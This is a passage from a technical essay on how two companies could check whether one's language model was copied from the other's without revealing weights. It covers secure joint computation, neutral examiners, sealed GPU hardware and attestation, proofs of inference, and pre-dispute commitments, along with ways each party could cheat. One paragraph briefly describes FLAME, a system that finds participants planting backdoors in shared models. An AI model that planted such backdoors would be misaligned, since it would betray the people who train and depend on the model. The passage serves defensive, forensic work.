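At the end, A has a share of 17 and B has a share of 85, and one of them has to send its share first. If A does, B can add the two, see that the answer is yes, and disconnect. A is then left with 17, which fits yes and no equally well. If B goes first, A can do the same. Authenticated shares don't help, because they detect false messages but not missing ones.

Splitting the exchange into many small messages doesn't remove the problem, because one message has to be the last, and its sender has already received everything it will get.

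In this dispute, however, B has a reason to stop only if the answer is yes, and A only if it is no. They could therefore agree in advance that a party who stops after receiving the other's share loses. But it is hard to prove who stopped, because an accidental disconnection looks the same as a deliberate one and each side can blame the other.

A simpler option is for both owners to send their final shares to a court official, who adds them and announces the answer. The official learns the yes-or-no answer and nothing about the weights. If one share doesn't arrive, the official knows whose is missing. This brings back a third party, but the owners need to trust the official much less than they would someone who receives both models.

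B could still stop the protocol earlier by sending a wrong number on purpose. The tag check would then fail, and both programs would halt without giving an answer. A knows that B cheated, because A followed the steps, but a court that sees only the failed check can't tell which side caused it. The agreement also has to limit how often they can try again, since every completed run reveals a little more about the weights.

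### Systems that compare hidden models

*Reliability Check via Weight Similarity in Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Edemacu, Jang and Kim, 2021) comes closest to this protocol, because it computes the cosine between two models' weights under encryption. It is meant for groups that train a shared model without pooling their data. The system compares each participant's weights with those of a trusted member, the initiator, and excludes participants whose weights differ too much, since a large difference suggests poor data.

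The initiator scales its weights to length one, encrypts them with Paillier, and sends them to a server. The server multiplies every encrypted weight by the same secret number *l* and passes them to a participant. The participant combines them with its own weights and decrypts the result, which is *l* times the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. It returns this result to the server, which divides by *l*.

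This design would be unsafe for A and B. The initiator and the participants share one decryption key, so a participant can decrypt the initiator's scaled weights as soon as they arrive. Multiplying the weights by *l* hardly hides them, because the participant knows that the original vector had length one and can divide by the new length. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and *l* is 7, the participant sees (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7, and divides by 7 to recover (0.6, 0.8). At most, it has to guess whether *l* was negative. The protocol therefore doesn't support Edemacu and colleagues' claim that a malicious participant learns nothing about the initiator's weights at this step. The participant can also send the server any score it likes. Giving A the only key and letting B subtract a random number, as in the dealer-free method above, would fix the leak.

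For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the reported computing times are 8.33 seconds for the initiator, 6.98 for a participant and 0.63 for the server. These times are a poor guide to how long larger models would take. With the simplest classifier, the initiator took 3.14 seconds on both the digits, which have 784 pixels, and colour images described by 3,072 numbers. A method that encrypts every weight separately should take about four times as long on the colour images.

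*FLAME* (2021) also compares hidden models, to find participants who are trying to plant a backdoor in a shared model. Two servers hold shares of every participant's model and jointly compute the cosine distances between them. With 100 participants and the largest model tested, one round took about 6 hours, including grouping and averaging the models. That is less than 5 seconds for each of the 4,950 pairs of models. The joint computation was up to a thousand times slower than the ordinary one. The two servers were on a fast local network, and neither owned any of the models.

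### A framework for copyright disputes

In *A Privacy-Preserving Testing Framework for Copyright Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) address the same kind of dispute as A and B's. Existing ownership tests required the owner to hand over the model, so they designed protocols that work on encrypted data.

The accuser and the accused each run their own model and send encrypted outputs to two servers. The decryption key is split between the servers, so neither can decrypt anything alone. The servers compute several measures of similarity. For some steps they use a garbled circuit, in which one server scrambles a calculation and the other carries it out without seeing the intermediate values. Wei and colleagues developed a method for absolute differences, which are awkward to compute in secret because the servers must first determine which of two hidden numbers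 is larger. The encrypted result goes to the accuser.

This requires A and B to trust that the two servers won't work together, because together the servers could decrypt everything. A and B could each choose one server, which would at least give each side a server with no reason to help the other side. Sending the result only to A avoids the question of who learns it first, but then A can suppress a result that clears B.

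The bigger weakness is that the framework compares outputs, which is an unreliable test of descent. B also supplies its own outputs, so it could run a different model, and the encryption would hide the substitution from A.

### SecureCROWN and ZKLoRA

SecureCROWN, the program that Song and colleagues tested against MP-SPDZ, shows how two parties can jointly check a property of a model whose weights stay secret, though it doesn't compare models. One party has an image classifier and the other has an image. They want to know whether a small change to the image, such as noise, could change the classifier's answer. SecureCROWN computes a lower limit on the correct answer's lead over another answer, across all changes up to an agreed size. If the limit is above zero, the classifier is robust for that image. Only the owner of the image learns the limit.

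The ordinary algorithm handles each hidden unit in one of three ways, depending on the lowest value *l* and the highest value *u* that the unit can take. If the program chose among them openly, it would reveal something about the weights. SecureCROWN therefore computes

α = max(*u*, 0) / (max(*u*, 0) + max(−*l*, 0))

for every unit, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Leaving out the constant, this gives 1 if both values are positive, 0 if both are negative, and 3/4 if *l* = −1 and *u* = 3. Every unit goes through the same steps, so the steps reveal nothing. A joint version of the robust test would need similar rewriting, because the usual ways of searching for the best pairing also depend on the data.

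In tests on eight networks, SecureCROWN always gave the same verdict as the ordinary algorithm. The table shows three of them, with weight counts estimated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Shortest reported time | Traffic between the parties | Material from the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 units | 16,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.77 MB | 39 MB |
| Digits, 5 layers of 256 units | 400,000 | 4.3 seconds | 113 MB | 5.7 GB |
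| Colour images, 10 layers of 200 units | 940,000 | 151 seconds | 604 MB | 31 GB |

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the dealer's material reaches 31 gigabytes. Most of the effort goes into repeated matrix products and comparisons, which A and B avoid by computing their invariants locally. For one inner product, the dealer could send each side a short random seed to generate its vector, plus one number.

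In *ZKLoRA*, Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025) consider a contributor who has trained a LoRA adapter for somebody else's base model. The user of the base model wants to check that the adapter works before paying, and the contributor wants to keep the adapter secret until then. The two sides run the combined model together, and the contributor proves in zero knowledge that it did its part correctly. Roy and colleagues report that checking each adapter module takes 1 to 2 seconds.

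The paper describes this as verifying "compatibility and lineage", but an adapter can be compatible with a model it wasn't trained on. Its matrices can be multiplied with the intermediate numbers of any model that has the right dimensions, so a correct calculation doesn't show which model the contributor used to train the adapter. The base model is also open source, so only one side has secret weights.

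### What nobody has built yet

No published implementation appears to compare two language models by their weights while keeping the weights secret. The joint part of the protocol consists of one long inner product and one comparison. General-purpose software for both already exists, so this part should not be the main obstacle.

The main thing missing is a proof that each owner entered the invariants of its committed weights. *HuRef* only proposes such a proof, which would also have to be connected to the masked vectors. The protocol also needs a tested version of the invariants that includes the normalisation weights. The whole protocol would then need a trial on real models, with one team trying to cheat.

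Without the proof, the protocol can still keep each owner's weights secret from the other, but B can get a score of 0 whenever it wants. That may be acceptable when both companies want the right answer, for example to find out which version of a licensed model went into a product, but not when A accuses B of theft.

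## Can a third party or sealed hardware hold both models?

The joint protocol favours simple scores because every extra step on secret numbers adds time and network traffic. If a neutral examiner or a sealed machine holds both models in readable form, ordinary software can compare them using any score, including the robust test that pairs hidden units. But A and B then have to trust that examiner or machine.

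### Handing both models to an examiner

Moving the models is easy. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A test could go as follows:

1. A and B agree in writing on the examiner, the score, the threshold and the exact form of the answer.
2. Both read the source code of the comparison program, compile it themselves, and sign its hash, a short value that changes if anything in the program changes.
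3. Each brings its weights on an encrypted drive to a site where the computer has no network connection, and keeps the key.
4. The examiner checks the program's hash, the owners enter their keys, and the program runs.
5. The examiner gives the answer to both sides at the same moment.
6. The examiner destroys the drives and the computer's storage while both sides watch.

A thief who steals an encrypted drive in transit can't read the model on it without the key. The models are most exposed during the test run, when the computer's memory holds both unencrypted. The computer should therefore come from neither party, and nobody should bring a phone or a spare drive into the room.

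American courts already handle secret source code in much the same way. The federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology cases, has a model order for patent disputes. Under it, the owner provides the code on a secured computer in a secured room without internet access, and the other side may not copy it onto any storage device. The other side's experts read the code there because they have to point the court to particular lines. But a comparison of weights produces a score, so nobody from A needs to look at B's file. Government institutes that test AI models before release are a weaker precedent, because they can study a model's behavior by querying it on the developer's servers, without holding the weights.

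A and B inspect the program for ways it could give false answers or leak secrets. B could have altered it to report a score of 0 whenever it recognises B's file, or A could have altered it to hide a few of B's weights in the last digits of a score printed to fifteen decimal places. Reading the code should catch much of this, and trial runs on public models can catch more. Before the secret models arrive, the examiner could check whether the program gives the right answer when it compares Llama 2 with a fine-tune of it, a disguised copy of it, and an independent model of the same architecture.

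If B's architecture is secret too, B has to supply the code that runs its model, and that code could access A's weights if they are on the same computer. The examiner should run the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can't reach other files.

Neither company will accept an examiner whom the other chose alone. A judge can appoint one, or each side can name a candidate and the two candidates can pick a third person. The harder problem is that people who know how to compare language models often work for companies that build them, or may want to later. An examiner who notices an unusual feature of B's architecture will remember it after the drives are gone. A contract can bar the examiner from developing models for some years. Having the program do the comparison also reduces the expertise the job requires, because the examiner mostly guards the room.

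### Could a false accuser use the test to steal a model?

*iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, argues that tests on weights are impractical in court because a company could use a false accusation to steal a competitor's weights. In the method it proposes, the judge can only query the suspected model.

This is a good reason not to give the accuser access, but a court can give access to the examiner alone. In *CHIP* (2025), a method for marking models, the plaintiff hands its evidence to an authority such as a court, and the authority modifies the suspected model and tests it. The plaintiff does not need to hold the model.

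A false accuser could still force B to put its weights at risk in one more place, so a judge might reasonably ask for evidence from queries first. The judge could also compare dates. In *DAWN* (2019), another method for marking models, the judge treats the model with the earliest published commitment as the original. Under that rule, an accuser who can't show an early commitment would have a weak claim, whatever the score.

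### Replacing the examiner with a machine

The judge in *DAWN* must keep everything the parties submit confidential, and must run the test and report the result correctly. The paper suggests that sealed hardware could do both.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out such a procedure for a developer with a secret model and an auditor with secret test questions, neither of whom trusts the other. With a second model in place of the questions, it would work for A and B:

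1. The machine loads the agreed program and generates a pair of keys inside the sealed area. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the machine can decrypt them.
2. The machine produces an attestation that contains a hash of the loaded program and the public key.
3. A and B each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they compiled themselves.
4. Each encrypts its weights with the public key and sends them.
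5. The machine decrypts both models, runs the comparison in a sandbox, and releases the result.
6. A second attestation ties the result to the hashes of the program and of both models.

The public key has to be inside the signed attestation. Otherwise the machine's operator could forward a genuine attestation, attach its own public key, and decrypt whatever A sends.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The sealed area had no GPU (the chip that normally runs large models), so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. According to the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $0.12 on the GPU, or 48 times as much in the sealed area. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the figures for an ordinary processor without protection.

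Other researchers have used sealed hardware to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such certificates as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Each certificate describes a single model, but settling the dispute requires a statement about two models.

### From the chip maker to the program

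A's trust in an attestation depends on a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced this chain for NVIDIA's H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

The chain starts in the factory, where a secret key unique to each GPU is burned into the chip and NVIDIA certifies the key. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from this key and measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It signs its attestations with the second key.

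The verifier follows five certificates back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. Finally, it compares the measurements in the attestation with a list of approved values, which also comes from NVIDIA.

This establishes only that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. The comparison program starts in a protected virtual machine on the computer's main processor. That processor is made by Intel or AMD and produces a separate attestation. The GPU check runs inside the virtual machine, so the agreed program has to include it. A and B therefore have to trust two manufacturers. If NVIDIA certified a GPU that secretly leaked data, A's checks would still succeed, because NVIDIA supplies everything A compares the chip with.

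Outsiders can't easily inspect the design either, because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, open parts of the software and intercepted messages. They found that the GPU encrypts the content of its control messages but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, so someone who controls the host computer could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The duration of a large transfer also partly reveals its size.

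These leaks don't expose any weights, which travel to the GPU through a different path. NVIDIA's closed CUDA software controls that path, and Gu and colleagues couldn't determine how secure the path is. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

A and B can compute simple scores, such as the cosine of the weights or the three invariants, in the protected virtual machine on the main processor, without a GPU. This takes longer, but they no longer have to trust NVIDIA.

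### Models too big for one GPU

The robust test runs texts through both models, which is slow without GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 140-gigabyte model, so several GPUs have to share the work and exchange intermediate results.

In NVIDIA's H100 generation, one protected virtual machine can include eight GPUs and the four switches between them. According to NVIDIA, the attestation then covers both the GPUs and the switches. But data travels between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, so someone who could tap the links might read it. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs. Its successor, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

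A and B could also avoid the links by running the models one block at a time on a single GPU. The program would load block 1 of A's model, run all the texts through it, save the results in protected memory, and continue with block 2. This requires a lot of loading, which is what sealed hardware slows down most.

### How much speed does the protection cost?

The table converts the published measurements to the same scale, the share of normal throughput that a model loses when the protection is on.

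| Hardware and task | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 answering requests, two models | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 swapping several models in and out | 31% to 41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Four or eight Blackwell GPUs, long answers | 1.5% or about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs, short answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One Blackwell GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |

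*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports speed differences of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the slower speed. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that unprotected throughput was 45% to 70% higher, mainly because loading each model in protected mode required encryption.

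The Blackwell figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The GPU's own calculations run at almost normal speed, and the delays arise when data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 commands per step, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

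Loading slows down far more. In one test, data reached the protected GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, although the rate was about 10 in another test in the same paper. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to load instead of about 3.

Encrypting the links between GPUs slows a model most while it reads its input, which is all the models do in a comparison that only runs texts through them. On eight linked GPUs, the comparison would probably slow down at least as much as the short-answer row of the table shows. That hardly matters for a dispute, because A and B run the comparison once, and even the largest loss in the table would make an hour's work take less than two hours.

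Neither Wang and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid tested whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### Where the machine stands

Researchers with physical access to sealed hardware have repeatedly broken its isolation. If the hardware is in B's building, B may therefore be able to read A's weights while the comparison runs.

B could do even more damage if it extracted the key that signs attestations. It could then run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the agreed program was running on sealed hardware. A would find the signature valid and send its weights encrypted with a key that B holds. B could also sign a false score.

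Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. The manufacturers have to fix these flaws with updates, so A and B should check that the attestation shows current versions before they send anything.

A should also insist on a setup in which only the protected virtual machine is trusted. NVIDIA documents a different setup for AI companies on dedicated computers, which keeps the building's owner out but still requires trusting the tenant's own administrators and host software. If B were the tenant, A would have to trust B's administrators.

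The protection doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps running, so whoever runs it can switch it off. B could therefore cut the connection after seeing the score, as in the joint protocol.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that the parties can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose two machines each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that both give a false result is at most 0.25%, but the chance that at least one exposes the weights is 9.75%. A and B fear losing their models more than repeating a test, so one well-guarded machine is probably better for them.

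The natural place for that machine is the examiner's locked room. When the GPU arrives, the owners can record its unique certificate so that no other device can take its place, then watch the room until they have destroyed the storage. The examiner could then read the models only by carrying out a difficult physical attack in front of witnesses, and an outsider with the skill to do this couldn't get near the machine.

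This works for two companies under the same court's jurisdiction. It is less useful to rival states because the chips come from a few manufacturers that one side may not trust, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

### What trust buys

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) used all three methods to score one party's model on another party's secret test questions. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B with 5,153 test passages.

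| Arrangement | Seconds per passage | Data sent for the whole test | What the owners have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party with an H100 | 0.0530 | 26 GB | The third party's honesty and security |
| H100 in sealed mode | 0.0535 | 26 GB | The manufacturers, and whoever guards the machine |
| Joint computation | 12.3 | 199,000 GB | The cryptography, and that both sides follow the protocol |

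At these rates, the test takes under five minutes with a third party or sealed hardware and more than 17 hours with joint computation. The joint version was secure only against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn the other side's secrets. It also required both sides to know the model's architecture, which sealed hardware can keep secret. Rajore and colleagues found the sealed version 1% slower than the third-party version, but they timed just ten passages. Wang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on the same type of GPU.

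Joint computation looks better for a score like the three invariants, which needs little computation on hidden numbers. Sealed hardware and examiners have the clearest advantage with the robust test, because no published protocol runs that test on hidden numbers and an examiner could use Zhu and colleagues' method as it is.

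## How can anyone know that the right weights were submitted?

The examiner in the locked room compares whatever files the owners bring. Suppose B sells access to a stolen copy of A's model but brings an old model that it trained itself and never released. The robust test gives a p-value that isn't significant, and the examiner truthfully reports no sign of descent. Sealed hardware, a joint computation or a zero-knowledge proof would give the same answer, which is correct for the old model but doesn't show whether the model B sells came from A.

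A commitment doesn't prove that B submitted the right weights, because B can commit to the old model as easily as to the one it sells. A proof can only show that the weights match a commitment, although *HuRef* claims that its proof ensures they come from the model the owner names. The weights don't identify the product they belong to, so evidence of that link has to come from outside the file.

### Matching the file to the service

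The answers that B's customers receive are one source of evidence. *HuRef* proposes, in its appendix on substitution, that B publish its commitment. Anyone could then ask B to prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer from its public service. If B serves a different model, the proof fails.

Cryptographers call this a proof of inference. The architecture, the question, the answer and the commitment are public, while the weights stay secret. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving the output of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, and larger models take longer. B can produce such a proof without A's weights.

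In a dispute, the check could go as follows:

1. B publishes a commitment *C* to the file it will enter in the comparison.
2. A court official sends new questions to B's service through ordinary customer accounts and records the answers.
3. The official picks some of the answers at random, and B proves that the weights behind *C* produce them.
4. A and B run the comparison on the weights behind the same *C*.

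B doesn't have to attach a proof to every answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that a provider can write the proof later for an answer it has already given, so B can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. The official, rather than A, should record the answers, because A could invent one that B never gave. B could also prevent this by signing its answers.

An exact match is strong evidence against an unrelated file. Suppose B's service always picks the most probable next token, and the old model would pick the same token as the stolen one 60% of the time. If we treat the tokens as independent, the probability that the old model would reproduce a 100-token answer is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻²². Many services pick tokens partly at random, so B would have to turn off the randomness for the test or commit to the random numbers in advance.

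B could try to evade the check by serving the old model to some customers and the stolen one to others. If 1% of all answers come from the stolen model, a random sample of 300 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if B recognises the official's accounts and always gives them the old model, even a million questions won't reveal the stolen one. The official would do better to sample answers that B's regular customers received and agreed to share.

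The proofs tie *C* to the model's behaviour, not to a particular file. If B shuffled the hidden units of the stolen model before committing, every proof would still succeed, so the comparison still needs a score that is unaffected by such changes. Gong and colleagues also show that a valid proof of inference does not guarantee that all the committed weights affect the model's output.

If an examiner or a sealed machine holds B's file, nobody needs a proof of inference. The comparison program can run the recorded questions through the file and check whether the same answers come out. The robust test already runs texts through both models, so this check adds little work.

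### Checking a few numbers instead of all of them

A full proof of inference covers every multiplication in the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) checks only a random sample. For each answer, B commits to the trace, the list of all the intermediate numbers the model computed. The verifier picks one output number, and B reveals the numbers and weights that feed into it. If these produce the output number, the verifier picks one of the revealed numbers at random and checks it the same way, continuing back through the layers to the question.

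Suppose a tiny network has inputs 1 and 2. One hidden unit adds the inputs and gets 3. The other doubles the first input, subtracts the second, and gets 0. The output is twice the first hidden unit plus the second, or 6.

Suppose B's service answered 8 because it ran another model. B can write 4 for the first hidden unit, which matches the output because 2 × 4 + 0 = 8. But that unit should be 1 + 2 = 3, so the verifier catches B if the random path goes through it. If the path goes through the second unit, the verifier finds no error, so B escapes detection half the time.

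If a forger confines the whole error to one unit in a layer of *N* units, each path has only a 1/*N* chance of detecting it. Llama-2-7B has layers 4,096 units wide, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths in this worst case. Each path needs a proof of about 3.4 megabytes, so separate proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model.

Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim a weaker guarantee, called other-model soundness. It covers a provider that runs a different model, whose answers clearly differ, and commits to that model's real trace. In one experiment, the base version of Llama-2-7B replaced the chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. The average mismatch rose from about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last, so the check could distinguish the two models.

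The researchers also used optimisation to try to forge traces for the chat version. Across about 3.5 million sampled paths, the mismatch never fell below 0.37. This is encouraging, but they leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. A company accused of theft also has more reason to forge traces than a provider that serves a cheaper model to save money.

In Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, the verifier concentrates on the layers that affect the output most. It also includes some layers at random, because a cheat who knew the selection rule would tamper with the others. If the verifier selects a tampered layer with probability *p*, a fraction ρ of that layer's numbers is wrong, and the verifier checks *k* of them, it catches the cheat with a probability of at least

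*p*(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.25, ρ = 0.01 and *k* = 300, the chance of detection is about 24% for one answer and 93% over ten. Baser and colleagues detected about 95% to 96% of attacks in experiments on four models. They also say checking commitments does "not establish provenance".

Neither method fits the dispute between A and B well. The verifier in *TensorCommitments* receives the whole model, but an examiner whom B trusts with its weights can just run the file. Each path check reveals some weights, so thousands of checks could expose much of B's file. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to make their method zero-knowledge, which would make it far more useful here.

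### When an honest file fails

An honest B may also fail an exact check, because computers round and the order of the steps affects the rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, because each sum is rounded back down, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

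The order of additions on a GPU can vary between runs, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. To keep one changed token from affecting later comparisons, the official can compare one token at a time. For each position in the recorded answer, B proves which token its committed weights would pick given the recorded tokens before it, and the official counts the mismatches.

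The official must then decide how many mismatches to allow. Suppose rounding makes the correct file disagree with 1% of the recorded tokens, while the old model disagrees with 40%. A limit of 5% easily separates them. But B could prepare a better decoy by distilling the stolen model into a new one that starts from random weights. If this decoy disagreed with only 2% of the tokens, it would pass, and the comparison of weights would probably find no sign of descent.

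The official could respond by lowering the limit to 1.5% and checking 10,000 tokens. The honest file would then have about 100 mismatches and the decoy about 200, with the limit at 150. If mismatches occur independently, the test would misclassify each file less than once in 1,000 runs. These rates are examples, and the official would have to measure the honest rate on B's own hardware. Such a faithful decoy would also be hard to make, and a company that had one could sell it instead of the stolen model.

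Sampled checks involve the same trade-off. Anchuri and colleagues warn that a very strict limit on the average mismatch may reject honest runs because of rounding. In their test on a small three-layer network, 2.5% of forged traces passed when the limit was 0.0046, and all passed when it was 0.308.

Many companies also serve a quantised model, with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. If B commits to the unrounded original, that model's answers will differ more often from those B's customers received, so B should commit to the file it serves. Rounding shouldn't hide descent. Even if the vector of rounding errors is a tenth as long as the weight vector and at right angles to it, the cosine between the rounded and original weights is still about 0.995.

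The alternative to tolerance is to make the computation repeatable to the last bit. Most zero-knowledge systems for AI can't check a GPU's exact results because they use fixed-point numbers, which round differently from the GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a proof system that follows the GPU's own rounding rules, combined with software that always adds numbers in the same order. They put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% when training a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The slowdown can be much larger with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several GPUs, because existing settings that make results repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89% for large transfers.

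### Committing before there is a dispute

B's choice of file is less suspicious if B made it before anyone accused B. A licence or a law could require every developer to register a commitment on the day it releases a model. Each update would need its own entry, so that an official could compare an answer from March with the file registered for March.

However, a thief expects to be accused and may register decoy weights on release day. The registry would therefore have to ask for proofs of inference from the start, even when there is no dispute.

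Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose starting even earlier, before training. Their design is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text:

1. **Opening commitment.** The developer publishes one short value that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights *W*₀. The procedure includes the architecture, so that stays secret too.
2. **First step.** An auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows from the committed procedure. The researchers call this the genesis proof.
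3. **Running record.** At every step, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate numbers per layer and add the hashes to a chain.
4. **Network observations.** A device on the cables between the computers hashes the data passing through.
5. **Spot checks.** The auditor picks a step and some random entries. The developer reruns the relevant calculations from stored weights and proves that the entries fit the record and the observed traffic.

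The network device supplies the only outside observation. The developer produces everything else, so without the device it could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device. In the weaker version, the developer's own network cards sign their observations, so the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer and firmware.

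A spot check of 4,605 random entries has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the entries. But that applies only to a step the auditor checks. B could train honestly for half a million steps, replace its weights with A's in a single step, and then continue training. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps out of a million, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the replacement.

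A similarity score could close this gap. In *HuRef*, versions of a model saved during one training run clearly resembled each other, whereas a sudden switch to unrelated weights would give a cosine similarity near 0. B has all of its saved versions, so it can prove the cosine between each one and the next. B could keep these cosines high by moving gradually towards A's weights over 50,000 steps, but then about 50 of the auditor's 1,000 random checks would fall on steps that break the declared procedure.

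The genesis proof shows that training began from the weights *W*₀, but not that *W*₀ was random. B could commit to A's finished model as *W*₀ and honestly record the training that followed. To rule this out, B would also have to prove that it generated *W*₀ from a short random seed.

The design doesn't yet cover several common features of current training:

- mixture-of-experts models
- reinforcement learning after pre-training
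- runs spread over several data centres
- traffic between GPUs inside one computer

B could therefore complete an honest pre-training run and then switch to A's model. A proof of similarity would help here too, because B knows both its recorded pre-trained weights and the weights it serves. If B proves that the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the served model almost certainly comes from the recorded run.

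None of this exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They call proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight, their riskiest milestone. They say nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean in the GPU's own arithmetic, since earlier systems have proved training steps for larger models in fixed-point arithmetic. A training record also can't help with an existing model unless its developer trains it again.

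### Taking the weights from the serving machines

A court could also send an examiner to B's data centre without warning. The examiner would pick some of the machines that answer customers and copy the weights they are using. If B doesn't want a copy to leave the building, it can give the examiner the random number from its commitment. The examiner uses that number and the machine's weights to compute the commitment there, and compares the result with *C*.

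B knows its own machines far better than a visiting examiner does, so it can hide a second data centre or make the software that reads the weights return the old model. Large models are also split across several GPUs, and the examiner has to reassemble them correctly. Before leaving, the examiner should therefore run recorded customer questions through the weights and compare the answers with the recorded ones. If they match, it matters little whether B altered its software.

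An inspection is most valuable when B uses the model only internally, because B then gives customers no answers that could be compared. But B can also deceive the examiner most easily in this case, because the examiner has to find the right machines without outside evidence of what they produce.

Sealed hardware could replace surprise visits. If B's serving machines included a hash of the loaded weights in each attestation, an official could compare that hash with the registered one at any time. B would have to run its whole service on such hardware, which would make the service slower.

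### A doctored original

A can cheat too, by submitting an "original" made to resemble B's model. For example, if B built its current model on an open-weight model it released last year, A can submit a fine-tune of that release.

If A has obtained B's weights, it could fake a match without a public ancestor by blending B's weights into its own. The average of two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. The blend would probably be useless as a language model, but a program that only compares weights wouldn't detect this. A should therefore have to pass the same check as B and show that its file gives the same answers as the product it says B copied.

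That check doesn't catch A if it sells a fine-tune of B's open release. To cover this case, A needs a commitment with a reliable date. The table shows how the dates change what a high score means once both files have passed the check.

| Dates of the commitments | Possible explanations for a high score |
|---|---|
| A committed before B started training | B built on A's model, or both built on an older one |
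| B committed before A started training | A built on B's model, or both built on an older one |
| Neither committed before the other started | Either could have built on the other's model, or both on an older one |

A could steal B's first model, register a fine-tune of it as the older model, and then accuse B of copying when B builds a second model on the first. B is protected only if it also registered its first model.

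A could also register thousands of files, including every popular open-weight model, and later open whichever commitment gives the highest score. So the registry should accept only one commitment per named release and check it against the product's answers at the time.

Even an accurate registration date shows only who had the weights, not who trained them. If B steals A's model and registers it before A does, a judge who follows the rule in *DAWN* of favouring the earliest commitment will wrongly decide for B. A record of the training run would be better evidence, because B would have to show an ordinary run that starts from random weights and ends at A's weights.

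## What does the result itself reveal?

Cryptography can hide everything in a comparison except its result. If the two companies agreed to output all of B's weights, even a perfectly secure joint computation would give them to A. The companies therefore have to judge separately what the result reveals. *Two Party Distribution Testing* (2018) distinguishes secure computation, which deals with how to compute a result without leaking anything more, from differential privacy, which deals with what the result itself may leak.

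### From one bit to a score for every layer

A and B could agree to reveal a yes-or-no answer, a rounded score, an exact score, or an exact score for every layer. The exact scores in the table come from *HuRef*, which compared each model's invariants with those of LLaMA-7B. The last two columns show each score rounded to the nearest ten and as a yes-or-no answer with a threshold of 60.

| Model | Training after LLaMA-7B | Exact score | Rounded | At least 60? |
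|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Fine-tuning on instructions | 99.95 | 100 | Yes |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations | 99.42 | 100 | Yes |
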